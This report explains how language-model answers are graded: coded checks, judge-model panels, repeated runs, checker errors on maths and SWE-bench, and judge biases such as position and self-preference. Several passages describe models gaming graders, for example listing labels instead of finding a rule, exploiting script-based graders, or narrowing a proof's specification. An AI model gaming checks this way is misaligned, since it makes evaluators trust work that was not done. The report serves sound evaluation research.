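# Deterministic checks, judge panels and repeated runs in evaluating language-model answers

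## Three kinds of evidence about an answer

Evaluating a language model means giving it a set of text inputs and grading the text it produces in reply. Developers do this to compare models, track a product across versions and decide whether a change is ready for release. Each input is called an item and may be a short question or a long task. Grading produces a verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two answers. The methods are still unsettled. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft guide to public comment in January 2026, the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

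Suppose a support assistant answers customers' questions about a shop's refund policy, and its team has written 200 test questions. Code can check the answers to 80 of them, because the right answer is a date, an amount, or a yes or no. For example, a customer who bought a kettle on 3 March under a 30-day policy has until 2 April to return it. The other 120 need judgement. In one, a customer writes that a gift arrived broken and that the deadline has passed. A good reply has to explain which rule applies and offer what the policy allows without sounding dismissive. The team must now decide whether to replace the assistant with a new version.

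### Why answers are hard to grade

Even the kettle question has many right answers. "2 April", "April 2nd" and "30 days from purchase, so the second of next month" all tell the customer the same thing, but code that looks for the exact string "2 April" rejects two of them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists this brittleness as a weakness of coded grading and notes that conversational tasks may have several correct solutions. Occasionally a model finds a solution that the test's author had not thought of. On a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the user better.

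The answers also change from one run to the next. A model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a correct date on one run and a wrong one on another. An assistant may answer one question correctly nine times in ten and another five times in ten, but a single run shows only one outcome for each. Reducing the randomness does not remove all variation, because a small change in the prompt's layout can still change the answer.

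### From word overlap to model judges

For years the usual automatic way to handle varied wording was to count shared words. BLEU (2002), designed for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), designed for summaries, score a text by its overlap with a reference that a person wrote. Both take little compute and are easy to inspect. But "you can return the kettle after 2 April" shares nearly every word with "you cannot return the kettle after 2 April", and a customer who acts on the wrong one loses money.

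Once models could follow written grading instructions, researchers began to use them as graders, called judges. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, credit two 2023 projects, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, with establishing OpenAI's GPT-4 as a stand-in for human evaluators. A judge receives the question, the answer and the criteria in ordinary language, so a new task needs a new prompt and little new code. However, nobody can inspect a judge's rule as they can inspect a word-count rule, and human review remains the standard against which evaluators test judges.

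### Checks, panels and repeated runs

A deterministic check is code that compares an answer with a fixed rule or reference and always returns the same result for the same answer. For the kettle question, it extracts the date from the reply and compares it with 2 April. It tests only whether the answer meets the stated rule, so a reply with the right date passes even if it also includes an invented restocking fee.

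No such rule exists for the broken gift, so the team uses a panel of several judge models that grade the same replies. Comparing their grades provides evidence on whether the verdict depends on which model did the grading. Many evaluations need both coded checks and model judges for a single item. In Anthropic's worked example of a refund for a frustrated customer, coded checks confirm that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and that it stayed within a limit of 100, while a judge uses a written rubric to grade empathy and how clearly the assistant explained things.

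Repeated runs test whether a result would recur, but the team has to be clear about what it repeats. It can grade the same stored answers again. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil-first language model, reports doing this with one judge at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random word choice. Over four passes through the same replies to 100 items, the judge found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. The verdict changed on 18 items across the last three passes alone. Regrading the same replies moved the count by as much as eleven, so a developer who graded once before a change and once after it could mistake a difference of that size for progress.

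The team can also rerun the whole test, from question to verdict, to see how much the model's answers vary. *AgentRewind* (2026) covers 82 tasks for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools), and a separate Python program for each task inspects the finished workspace. An audit of the programs found no randomness in their judgments, and identical final states received identical verdicts. But when the researchers ran every configuration three times from scratch, only 490 of 656 combinations of task, strategy and model (74.7%) gave the same result all three times. The rest varied because the agents did something different from run to run.

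Rerunning with the random seed fixed tests something even narrower, whether a recorded session replays faithfully. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) used two such reruns to test recorded agent sessions, and states that they do not estimate how often a system with random behaviour would fail. For the refund assistant, a faithful replay of one good conversation helps with debugging but does not show how often the assistant fails.

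### Reliability, repeatability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. Validity is how well a verdict reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

Repeatability, the narrowest form of reliability, is how far the same procedure gives the same verdict when run again on the same input. The term comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which writes the field's international vocabulary, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* that requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time. Comparisons across different operators and measuring systems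 fall under JCGM's reproducibility condition. Asking several judge models about one answer is a comparison of this second kind, and the usual measure is inter-judge agreement, which is how far different judges give the same verdict on the same answer.

Suppose the refund team has a judge compare the old and new replies in pairs, and the judge always prefers the reply that comes first. It is perfectly repeatable, returning the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order. The new version wins 200 to 0 if its replies always come first and loses 200 to 0 if the team swaps the order, so the team learns nothing about the replies from either result. Real judges show a milder form of this preference, called position bias. A second judge with the same bias would agree with the first on every pair, but high agreement does not correct a bias that judges share (Stanford AIMS Lab chapter).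 Repeating the comparisons doesn't help either, because repetition averages out random error but not constant error.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction as two probabilities, measured by editing an answer and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, such as a change of layout. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict. A sound judge scores high on both. A judge that always returns "pass" has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that switches its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but each has an average score of 0.5. The paper also proves that every combination of S and R is possible, so evidence that a judge is stable,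 however strong, does not guarantee any minimum sensitivity.

They then measured seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits mattered. At a comparable level of stability, the judges had S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, meaning their verdicts rarely changed when an edit didn't matter, but also failed to change for about two thirds of the edits that did. The judges were worse at detecting that a claim had become more definite than that it had been broadened to cover more cases. This is one narrow kind of judgement, and refund advice may be easier to judge. But changing "you may get a refund" to "you will get a refund" also makes a claim more definite, so the team would want to try that edit on its own judge.

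A small legal study suggests that judges on a panel can agree with one another while matching human ratings only weakly. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three judge models and three senior law students rate a model's reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For thoroughness, the judges' agreement with one another reached 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. However, the students' own alpha was just 0.09, largely because nearly all their ratings were near the top of the scale; they were within a point of each other 87% of the time. Such similar ratings leave little variation for any judge to correlate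 with, so the study is better evidence that agreement within a panel proves little than that these judges were poor.

A deterministic check can also give repeatable but invalid results. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose check replayed the reference solution in the agent's environment and never undid the changes. As a result, anyone who scored a session after it ended was grading the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

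"Reliability" has a second meaning in this field. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the NIST guide, applies the word to the AI system, in the engineering sense of performing as required without failure. From here on, "reliability" refers to the measurement, and an assistant whose answers vary in quality from run to run is called "inconsistent".

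### What "oracle" means

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct, and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* uses the word that way. Laddha and colleagues do too when they describe a "programmatic oracle", a coded rule for whether two answers are equivalent, but they also call two large models oracles because those models' scores serve as the reference. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), the oracle is a small, expensive sample of trusted judgements used to calibrate cheap judge scores. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies software that picks a model for each incoming question, and its oracle is a hypothetical picker with advance knowledge of which models will answer correctly. No deployed system has that knowledge, so the oracle's performance is an upper bound.

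In this report, "deterministic oracle" means a deterministic check, and "oracle" has no other meaning. Trusted labels are verdicts that a team accepts as correct for a subset of items, based on careful human review or a sound deterministic check.

### What a score of 84% can mean

Evaluators often combine all their verdicts into one number. For the refund assistant, the simplest such number is the share of the 200 items that pass. Suppose the old version passed 160 items, or 80%, and the new one passes 168, or 84%. At least two quite different new versions could produce that result.

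| | Old version | New version, case A | New version, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded checks passed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Judged replies passed | 88 of 120 (73%) | 92 of 120 (77%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| All items | 160 of 200 (80%) | 168 of 200 (84%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |

In case A both parts improved. In case B the assistant became much better at replies that need judgement, but its wrong dates, amounts and yes-or-no answers rose from 8 to 20. A shop that has to honour what its assistant promises would probably keep the old version. This kind of failure is common. Princeton University researchers went through transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ2-bench, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent violation across all the models. The final accuracy scores did not show this.

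The result in Case A is also ambiguous. If the 92 judged passes are majority votes of three judges, all of them may be unanimous, or 40 may be two-to-one votes that would each be reversed if one judge in the majority changed their vote. The judges may also pass any courteous reply, in which case the 92 is just the number of courteous replies.

Recurrence is whether the same questions fail each time the test is run. Suppose the team runs the test three times and gets about 84% each time. If the same 32 questions fail on every run, the other 168 pass all three, and the team can repair those 32. If instead the failures fall at random, at the rates in the table, the expected number of questions that pass all three runs is 80 × 0.95³ + 120 × 0.767³, or about 123. The average score is the same, but there is no fixed set of bad questions to repair.

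Some evaluation software already keeps these results apart. In *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for testing models and agents, a judge's opinion on whether a task succeeded never overrides a verified coded check, and the software records any disagreement between them. Over repeated trials, it reports the majority outcome and treats a tie as unknown.

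## What deterministic checks establish and what they miss

A pass from a deterministic check shows that an answer is good only if the rule, the reference and the code that reads the answer are all sound. A fault in any of them produces the same wrong verdict on every run.

### From reply to verdict

Most checks on text answers have four steps. For the kettle question, the code extracts "April 2nd" from the reply, normalises it to a standard form such as 04-02, compares that with the stored reference and returns pass or fail. Real checkers add fallbacks. The maths checker in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) takes the answer that follows the model's reasoning, parses it with the open-source library Math-Verify, and passes it if the resulting string equals the reference. If the strings differ, the checker runs Math-Verify's equivalence test. The Skywork team had to wrap the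 reference in the typesetting command for a boxed answer before parsing it, because parsing the bare reference could change the expression.

Laddha and colleagues built SLMJury to test small language models as judges, and they needed correct verdicts to compare the judges with. Their programmatic oracle supplies these. On school maths problems, where the model should write its answer after a "####" marker, the code looks there first. If it finds nothing, it tries a boxed value, then a phrase such as "the answer is", then a number with commas, and finally the last number in the text. It strips dollar signs, commas, percent signs and units, and turns "2 million" into 2,000,000. Two numbers a and b count as equal if the cleaned strings match or if

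|a − b| / max(|a|, |b|) < 10⁻⁹

The code treats two zeros as equal. If exactly one number is zero, it uses the absolute difference instead of the relative error, which would be 1 however small the other number was. For multiple-choice questions the code compares letters, and for competition maths it tries five methods in turn, from comparing cleaned strings to using algebra software.

These rules contain choices that a reader cannot see from the final score. The code strips units, so "5 kg" and "5 miles" count as the same answer. It also strips percent signs, so "50%" becomes 50 rather than 0.5. An answer of 0.333 fails against a reference of one third because its relative error of 0.001 exceeds the tolerance.

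### The main types

| Type | Rule | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The cleaned answer equals the reference, "B" | "b" | "C" |
| Numerical tolerance | The answer is within 0.01 of 12.00 | 12.004 | 12.40 |
| Symbolic equivalence | Algebra software finds no difference from x² + 2x + 1 | (x + 1)² | x² + 1 |
| Schema validation | The output has a true-or-false field "eligible" and a numeric field "refund" | eligible: true, refund: 40 | eligible: "yes", no refund field |
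| Unit tests | The program returns the expected output for chosen inputs | Returns 2 April for a purchase on 3 March | Returns 3 April |
| Final-state inspection | After the agent stops, the shop's records show one refund of $40 on the order | The refund is in the records | The agent promised a refund and never issued it |

Schema validation checks only the structure of an answer, so a refund of 4,000 passes even when the correct amount is 40. Unit tests and final-state inspection examine what a program or an agent did, which is closer to what the customer cares about, but they cover only the inputs and records that someone chose to examine. If the inspection covers only one order, an agent that also refunded another order will still pass.

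### Correct answers that fail

A deterministic check can mark a correct answer wrong at the first step, when it extracts the answer from the response. If an assistant replies, "You have until 2 April, which is 30 days after purchase," a checker that falls back on the last number in the text will extract 30 instead of the date. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. In one case, a parser's fallback rewarded a broken prompt.

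Sometimes the code extracts no answer. In SLMJury, it recovered an answer from 4,690 (93.8%) of the 5,000 MATH replies by the weaker of two models. Laddha and colleagues say in one place that they count such failures as incorrect and in another that they exclude them. If 2,500 replies were correct, the model would score 50% under the first rule and 53.3% under the second.

A checker may reject a correct answer because of how it is written, even when the answer was extracted correctly. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error. Xin also made edits that did change the meaning, to test for false accepts. Over 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two of the four were configurations of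 Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejects by the library's default configuration, which could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

Models do not produce these variants at the rates Xin used, so the figures do not show how many points a model would lose. Other studies use real model answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares three rule-based maths checkers on answers from a DeepSeek reasoning model, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checkers' precision was at least 0.99, meaning that at most one accepted answer in a hundred was wrong. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics and only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. GPT-4o's labelling mistakes also affect these rates. A separate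 test on 500 MATH problems had a similar result, with 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a much larger figure from *TinyV* (2025). Of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. This figure is a share of rejected answers, so it can be much higher than the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. For example, if a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and the checker rejects 10.4% of those along with all 200 wrong ones, 83 of the 283 rejected answers are correct, or 29%.

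Deterministic checks can also reject correct scientific outputs. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 1,200 verdicts that found six false rejects. In all six, the submitted surface had the same geometry as the reference but a different mesh.

### How much tolerance to allow

Loosening a check so that it accepts more correct answers can also make it accept wrong ones. One checker in Xin's study returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, but it never rejected one it could parse. Because it allowed a relative error of 10⁻⁴, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it could parse when the reference was 10,000 or more. For example, it would accept 10,001 for a reference of 10,000, because the two differ by just under one part in ten thousand.

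SLMJury uses the same kind of rule with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, so an off-by-one error passes only when the number is about a billion or more. Laddha and colleagues present a relative tolerance's identical treatment of small and large numbers as an advantage. It is one for measured quantities, such as weights, but a count that is off by one is wrong at any size, so the check for counts should require exact equality.

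### Wrong code that passes

Exact matching is a poor way to grade code. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches (changes to a program's code) differed in syntax from the developer's own. Coding benchmarks therefore run the program. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real problem report from a software project and writes a patch. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, one group of tests checks whether the patch fixes the problem, another checks whether it has broken anything else, and the patch has to pass both. Human reviewers selected 500 of these tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

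One task in Django, a framework for building websites, requires the code to pass a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the correct patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though all of them would have failed on a password stored as a number.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps systematically. They had a model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, followed by new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

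The size of this correction depends on the method used to check the patches. An earlier method, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding tests that must all pass cannot increase the number accepted from a fixed set of patches. A higher rejection count is therefore not in itself evidence of a better check. Yu and colleagues offer evidence that their rejections were mostly deserved. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, with smaller numbers of other errors.

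*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a different method and left more cases open. It examined 877 patches by three systems, according to Wu and colleagues, who give the counts reported here. Running all of the projects' own tests, instead of the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 wrong patches. The researchers then generated inputs on which a patch and the reference fix behaved differently. This flagged 260 patches, 215 of which the full set of project tests had missed. They inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand and found 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. For the uncertain patches, about two thirds of the sample, the problem report did not make clear which behaviour was right, so someone would have to decide what the software should do before any further test could check it.

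These counts come from patches by systems that were trying to fix the problem. A system searching for weak tests could get more wrong patches past them. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that found a passing patch known to be wrong for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% with a single attempt.

### Correct code that fails

Tests can also require details missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests accepted only behaviour specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before reporting their results. Excluding all 53 tasks still left 1,683 rejected patches.

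The benchmark's original tests have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject correct solutions. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, according to Wu and colleagues. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models struggled with, the percentage can't be applied to the other 362. But even if every other task is sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, have faulty tests. The best score had by then reached 80.9%, so these tests could account for much of the remaining failures.

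OpenAI later examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the flawed tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading, and OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark.

Having a model write the missing tests is not an easy way to fix the gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the tests models wrote to close known gaps were defective and rejected the reference patch. The team could at least detect that fault automatically by running each new test on a solution already known to be correct.

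The code that reads the test logs needs checking as well. UTBoost repaired this code, and the repair alone changed the recorded outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### Wrong references and empty passes

If the refund team had miscounted and stored 3 April as the deadline, the check would fail every correct reply and pass every reply that gave that date. Published test sets often contain such errors. The studies Gupta and Joshi review found faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions that a model had to turn into database queries.

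Checking where two methods disagree is a good way to find errors. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of the labels were wrong and six of the flags were false alarms, so automatically trusting either the labels or the tests would have left errors in place.

An answer can also pass a correct check while defeating its purpose. One benchmark asks models to work out a general rule that sorts examples into classes, but its checker tests only the resulting labels. Gupta and Joshi report that, on up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained against this checker listed a label for each example instead of finding a rule. They also report that 13 leading models exploited script-based graders of agent tasks at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

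Even a valid formal proof can accompany a program that doesn't do the original task. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list and prove that it works. If the model adds the condition that the list must already be in order, a program that returns the list unchanged meets the specification, and the proof is valid. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an audit that runs before scoring, compares the submission with the original task, and rejects added conditions that narrow the problem. The audit also rejects any instruction that makes the proof checker accept a step without proof.

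The refund team can likewise check for unwanted effects by confirming that the right order has exactly one refund and that no other order has changed. If errors remain, trusted labels can help the team estimate the error rates and correct the average score, but this correction does not identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

### Judges and countable rules

A team that gets too many false rejects may want a judge to check simple rules as well. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested how consistently judges apply such rules. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements from invented employee profiles. The same models then judged whether each text followed a list of instructions, such as a 200-word limit, and gave a short reason for each verdict. Each model graded every text 90 times at temperature zero, for a total of 115,200 judgements.

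The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, but the reasons were less consistent. Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each reason, such as the word count it gave, and measured how often the most common version appeared. For the 200-word limit, the judge's most common count appeared in 19.38% of runs on average. For a word limit in the career statements, the figure was 29.84%. Reasons were far more stable when the judge could quote something specific, reaching 99.21% for a check on whether a review contained a required phrase.

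The verdicts held steady because a judge that counts 185 words on one run and 192 on the next passes the text both times. For a text of 198 words, a similar error could put the count on either side of the limit. The study measured stability, not accuracy, so it does not show how many verdicts were wrong. It also used older judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and current models may count better.

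Shergadwala concludes that auditors should use code to check everything it can verify, including word limits, data formats and exact phrases, and keep judges for matters such as tone. This advice largely holds even as models improve. Once the team has decided whether "thirty-day" is one word or two, code counts the words exactly and costs almost nothing to run.

### Broken test items

The test items need checks too. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a study of whether judges can pick the faithful answer from a pair when the other answer is false. A model wrote the Turkish answers, and the English pairs came from an existing benchmark. One judge, GLM, chose correctly on about 64% of the Turkish pairs and 96% of the English ones.

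This 32-point gap looked reliable. The Turkish weakness had first appeared with 50 items, and it held with 500. Ballı's explanation was that the judge's training data probably contained little Turkish. When a different model wrote the Turkish answers, GLM chose correctly every time, which seemed to show the effect came from a particular pairing of writer and judge.

The apparent effect came from a mistake in the program, which applied the same limit of five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the judges' verdicts and to the false answers one model wrote. Five tokens were enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but they cut the false answers to about two words. When Ballı finally read these answers, 81.0% were the beginning of a pleasantry such as "Of course" and 12.2% were identical to the correct answer, so the judge had no real choice to make. The larger sample had made the result more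 precise without correcting this error. After Ballı gave the writing step its own limit of 300 tokens, GLM chose correctly on all 80 items in the new test.

Ballı argues that code can catch such faults when a script makes the false answers by a fixed rule, but not when a model writes them freely. In a demonstration, a script was meant to change the first number in each of 50 sentences, but a planted fault left 20 unchanged. Comparing each result with its original caught all 20 and raised no false alarms. Ballı's distinction is a little too sharp, because the same comparison would have caught the exact copies in the Turkish data, and a minimum length would have flagged most of the fragments. Neither check would catch a fluent "false" answer that happened to be true.

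For that, somebody has to read the items. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number n that gives a probability C of seeing at least one faulty item is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 99% chance, a reader needs 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are.

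## How a single judge reaches a verdict and where it errs

The refund team needs a judge for the 120 questions that no coded rule can settle. A judge's verdict is generated text, so code has to extract it just as it extracts a date from a reply. Anything that affects what a model writes, including the order of material in its prompt, can also affect the verdict.

### What a judge receives and returns

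| Format | The judge receives | The judge returns | Example for the broken gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | The question, one reply, the criteria and a scale | A number, or pass or fail | 4 out of 5 for tone |
| Comparing two answers | The question and two replies, A and B | A, B or, if the prompt allows it, a tie | B |
| Marking a checklist | The question, one reply and a list of yes-or-no statements | A yes or no for each statement | Names the right rule: yes. Offers what the policy allows: no |

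A score lets the team follow one assistant over time, provided a 4 means the same in June as in March. A comparison avoids that problem but gives only a relative result, so a reply can win even when both are bad. A checklist shows which requirements a reply missed, but covers only those its writer thought to list.

Some evaluations combine scoring and ranking. In a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, each judge received eight models' answers to a physician's question, in random order and without the models' names. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight. The prompt stated that the ranking did not have to follow the scores.

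A judge's overall verdict may depart from its own criterion scores even when the prompt doesn't permit it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports that many widely used judges do not faithfully follow the scoring scheme in their prompt. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure this by fitting a formula that predicts the overall score from the criterion scores. The worse the fit, the less the stated criteria explain the verdict. If the refund team wants tone to count for a fifth of the total, it should calculate the weighted total in code, because a judge asked for an overall score may weight the criteria differently.

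### Position bias

To test a judge for position bias, evaluators run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the two replies the second time. They don't need trusted labels for this test, because a judge that picks whichever reply is shown first both times must be wrong at least once.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, tended to favour the second summary when the article came last and the first when the article came first.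 A published figure for a judge's position bias may therefore not hold for a prompt with a different layout.

Judges also differ greatly in how order affects them. In *BayesJudge* (2026), another test on summaries, the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second both times on 794 of these pairs and the one shown first both times on only one. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 pairs, with a much weaker lean towards the summary shown second.

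*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five older judges, but the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge can pass it just by detecting that the two texts match. The refund team would learn more by showing the judge pairs of different real replies in both orders.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when a judge cannot separate two answers on quality. When they let judges answer "Equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before choosing, disagreement between verdicts on the two answer orders fell by 44% to 65%. However, a judge that always answered "Equal" would never disagree with itself, so the team should also report how many pairs still have a winner.

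Order can still bias a judge that scores one reply at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options and the order of the criteria can both have this effect. The team can test for it by changing each order and comparing the scores.

### Length and formatting

The team can test whether a judge prefers longer answers by padding a reply without adding anything useful. A sound judge should call the two versions a tie. Soumik did this with 50 pairs in which the longer answer was about 2.8 times the length of the shorter one, and scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, so both clearly favoured padding. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. Because some judges favour longer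 answers and others don't, applying the same length penalty to all of them would make some worse.

Formatting had a larger effect. When two versions had the same content but only one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text), four of the five judges favoured the markdown version by 0.40 to 0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

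The summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study differed in length, though none had been deliberately padded, and the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Some of those wins may have been deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the article. The researchers then set each summary a target of 10% of its article's length, used code to count the words, and sent back any draft that missed the target by more than a tenth. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. The check was needed because one model, when given the target, met it in only 7% of its first drafts.

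### Preference for a model's own answers

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer does not measure bias, because that answer may really be better. Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer:

D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

Across 620 questions from practising physicians, judge models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favoured their own answers, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced this preference by only 0.094 places.

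A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. A model that tends to write exhaustive answers may also give exhaustive answers high marks. The cause hardly matters for a release decision, because the model's answers get an unearned advantage either way.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are more sceptical about self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with a similarly inferior one from a third model and repeated the test. If the judge is just unsure on hard questions, the two probabilities should be about the same, so only the excess for its own answer counts as self-preference. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own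 inferior answers with an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points higher than for comparable answers from other models. Across the experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

This does not account for the medical result. Roytburg and colleagues tested older models, many of them small. Uncertainty also affects rankings differently. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers too high if they were weak and too low if they were strong, so these errors would cancel out across the eight judges, but all eight placed their own answers too high.

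A label saying who produced an answer can bias a judge that otherwise shows no preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges rate selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not reveal the source. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections. With labels, they scored a selection higher when it was attributed to them and lower when it was attributed to another source, regardless of who had made it. The refund team should therefore remove phrases such as "your earlier reply" from the judge's prompt.

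Some judges also favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that found this preference within model families and among models that behave similarly. If the old assistant runs on a Claude model and the new one on a GPT model, a judge from a third family is a safer choice.

### Leniency and Cohen's kappa

A lenient judge passes too many bad answers. To measure this, the team can plant an error in each of several good answers, such as a wrong deadline or a promise the policy does not allow, and count how many still pass. Feuer and colleagues include subtle errors of this kind among the edits they propose for testing a judge.

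High agreement with human reviewers can hide leniency. If 90% of the replies are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with an accurate reviewer 90% of the time. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges recommends measures that correct for chance agreement for this reason. The most common is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

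Here pₒ is the share of items on which the judge and the human agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

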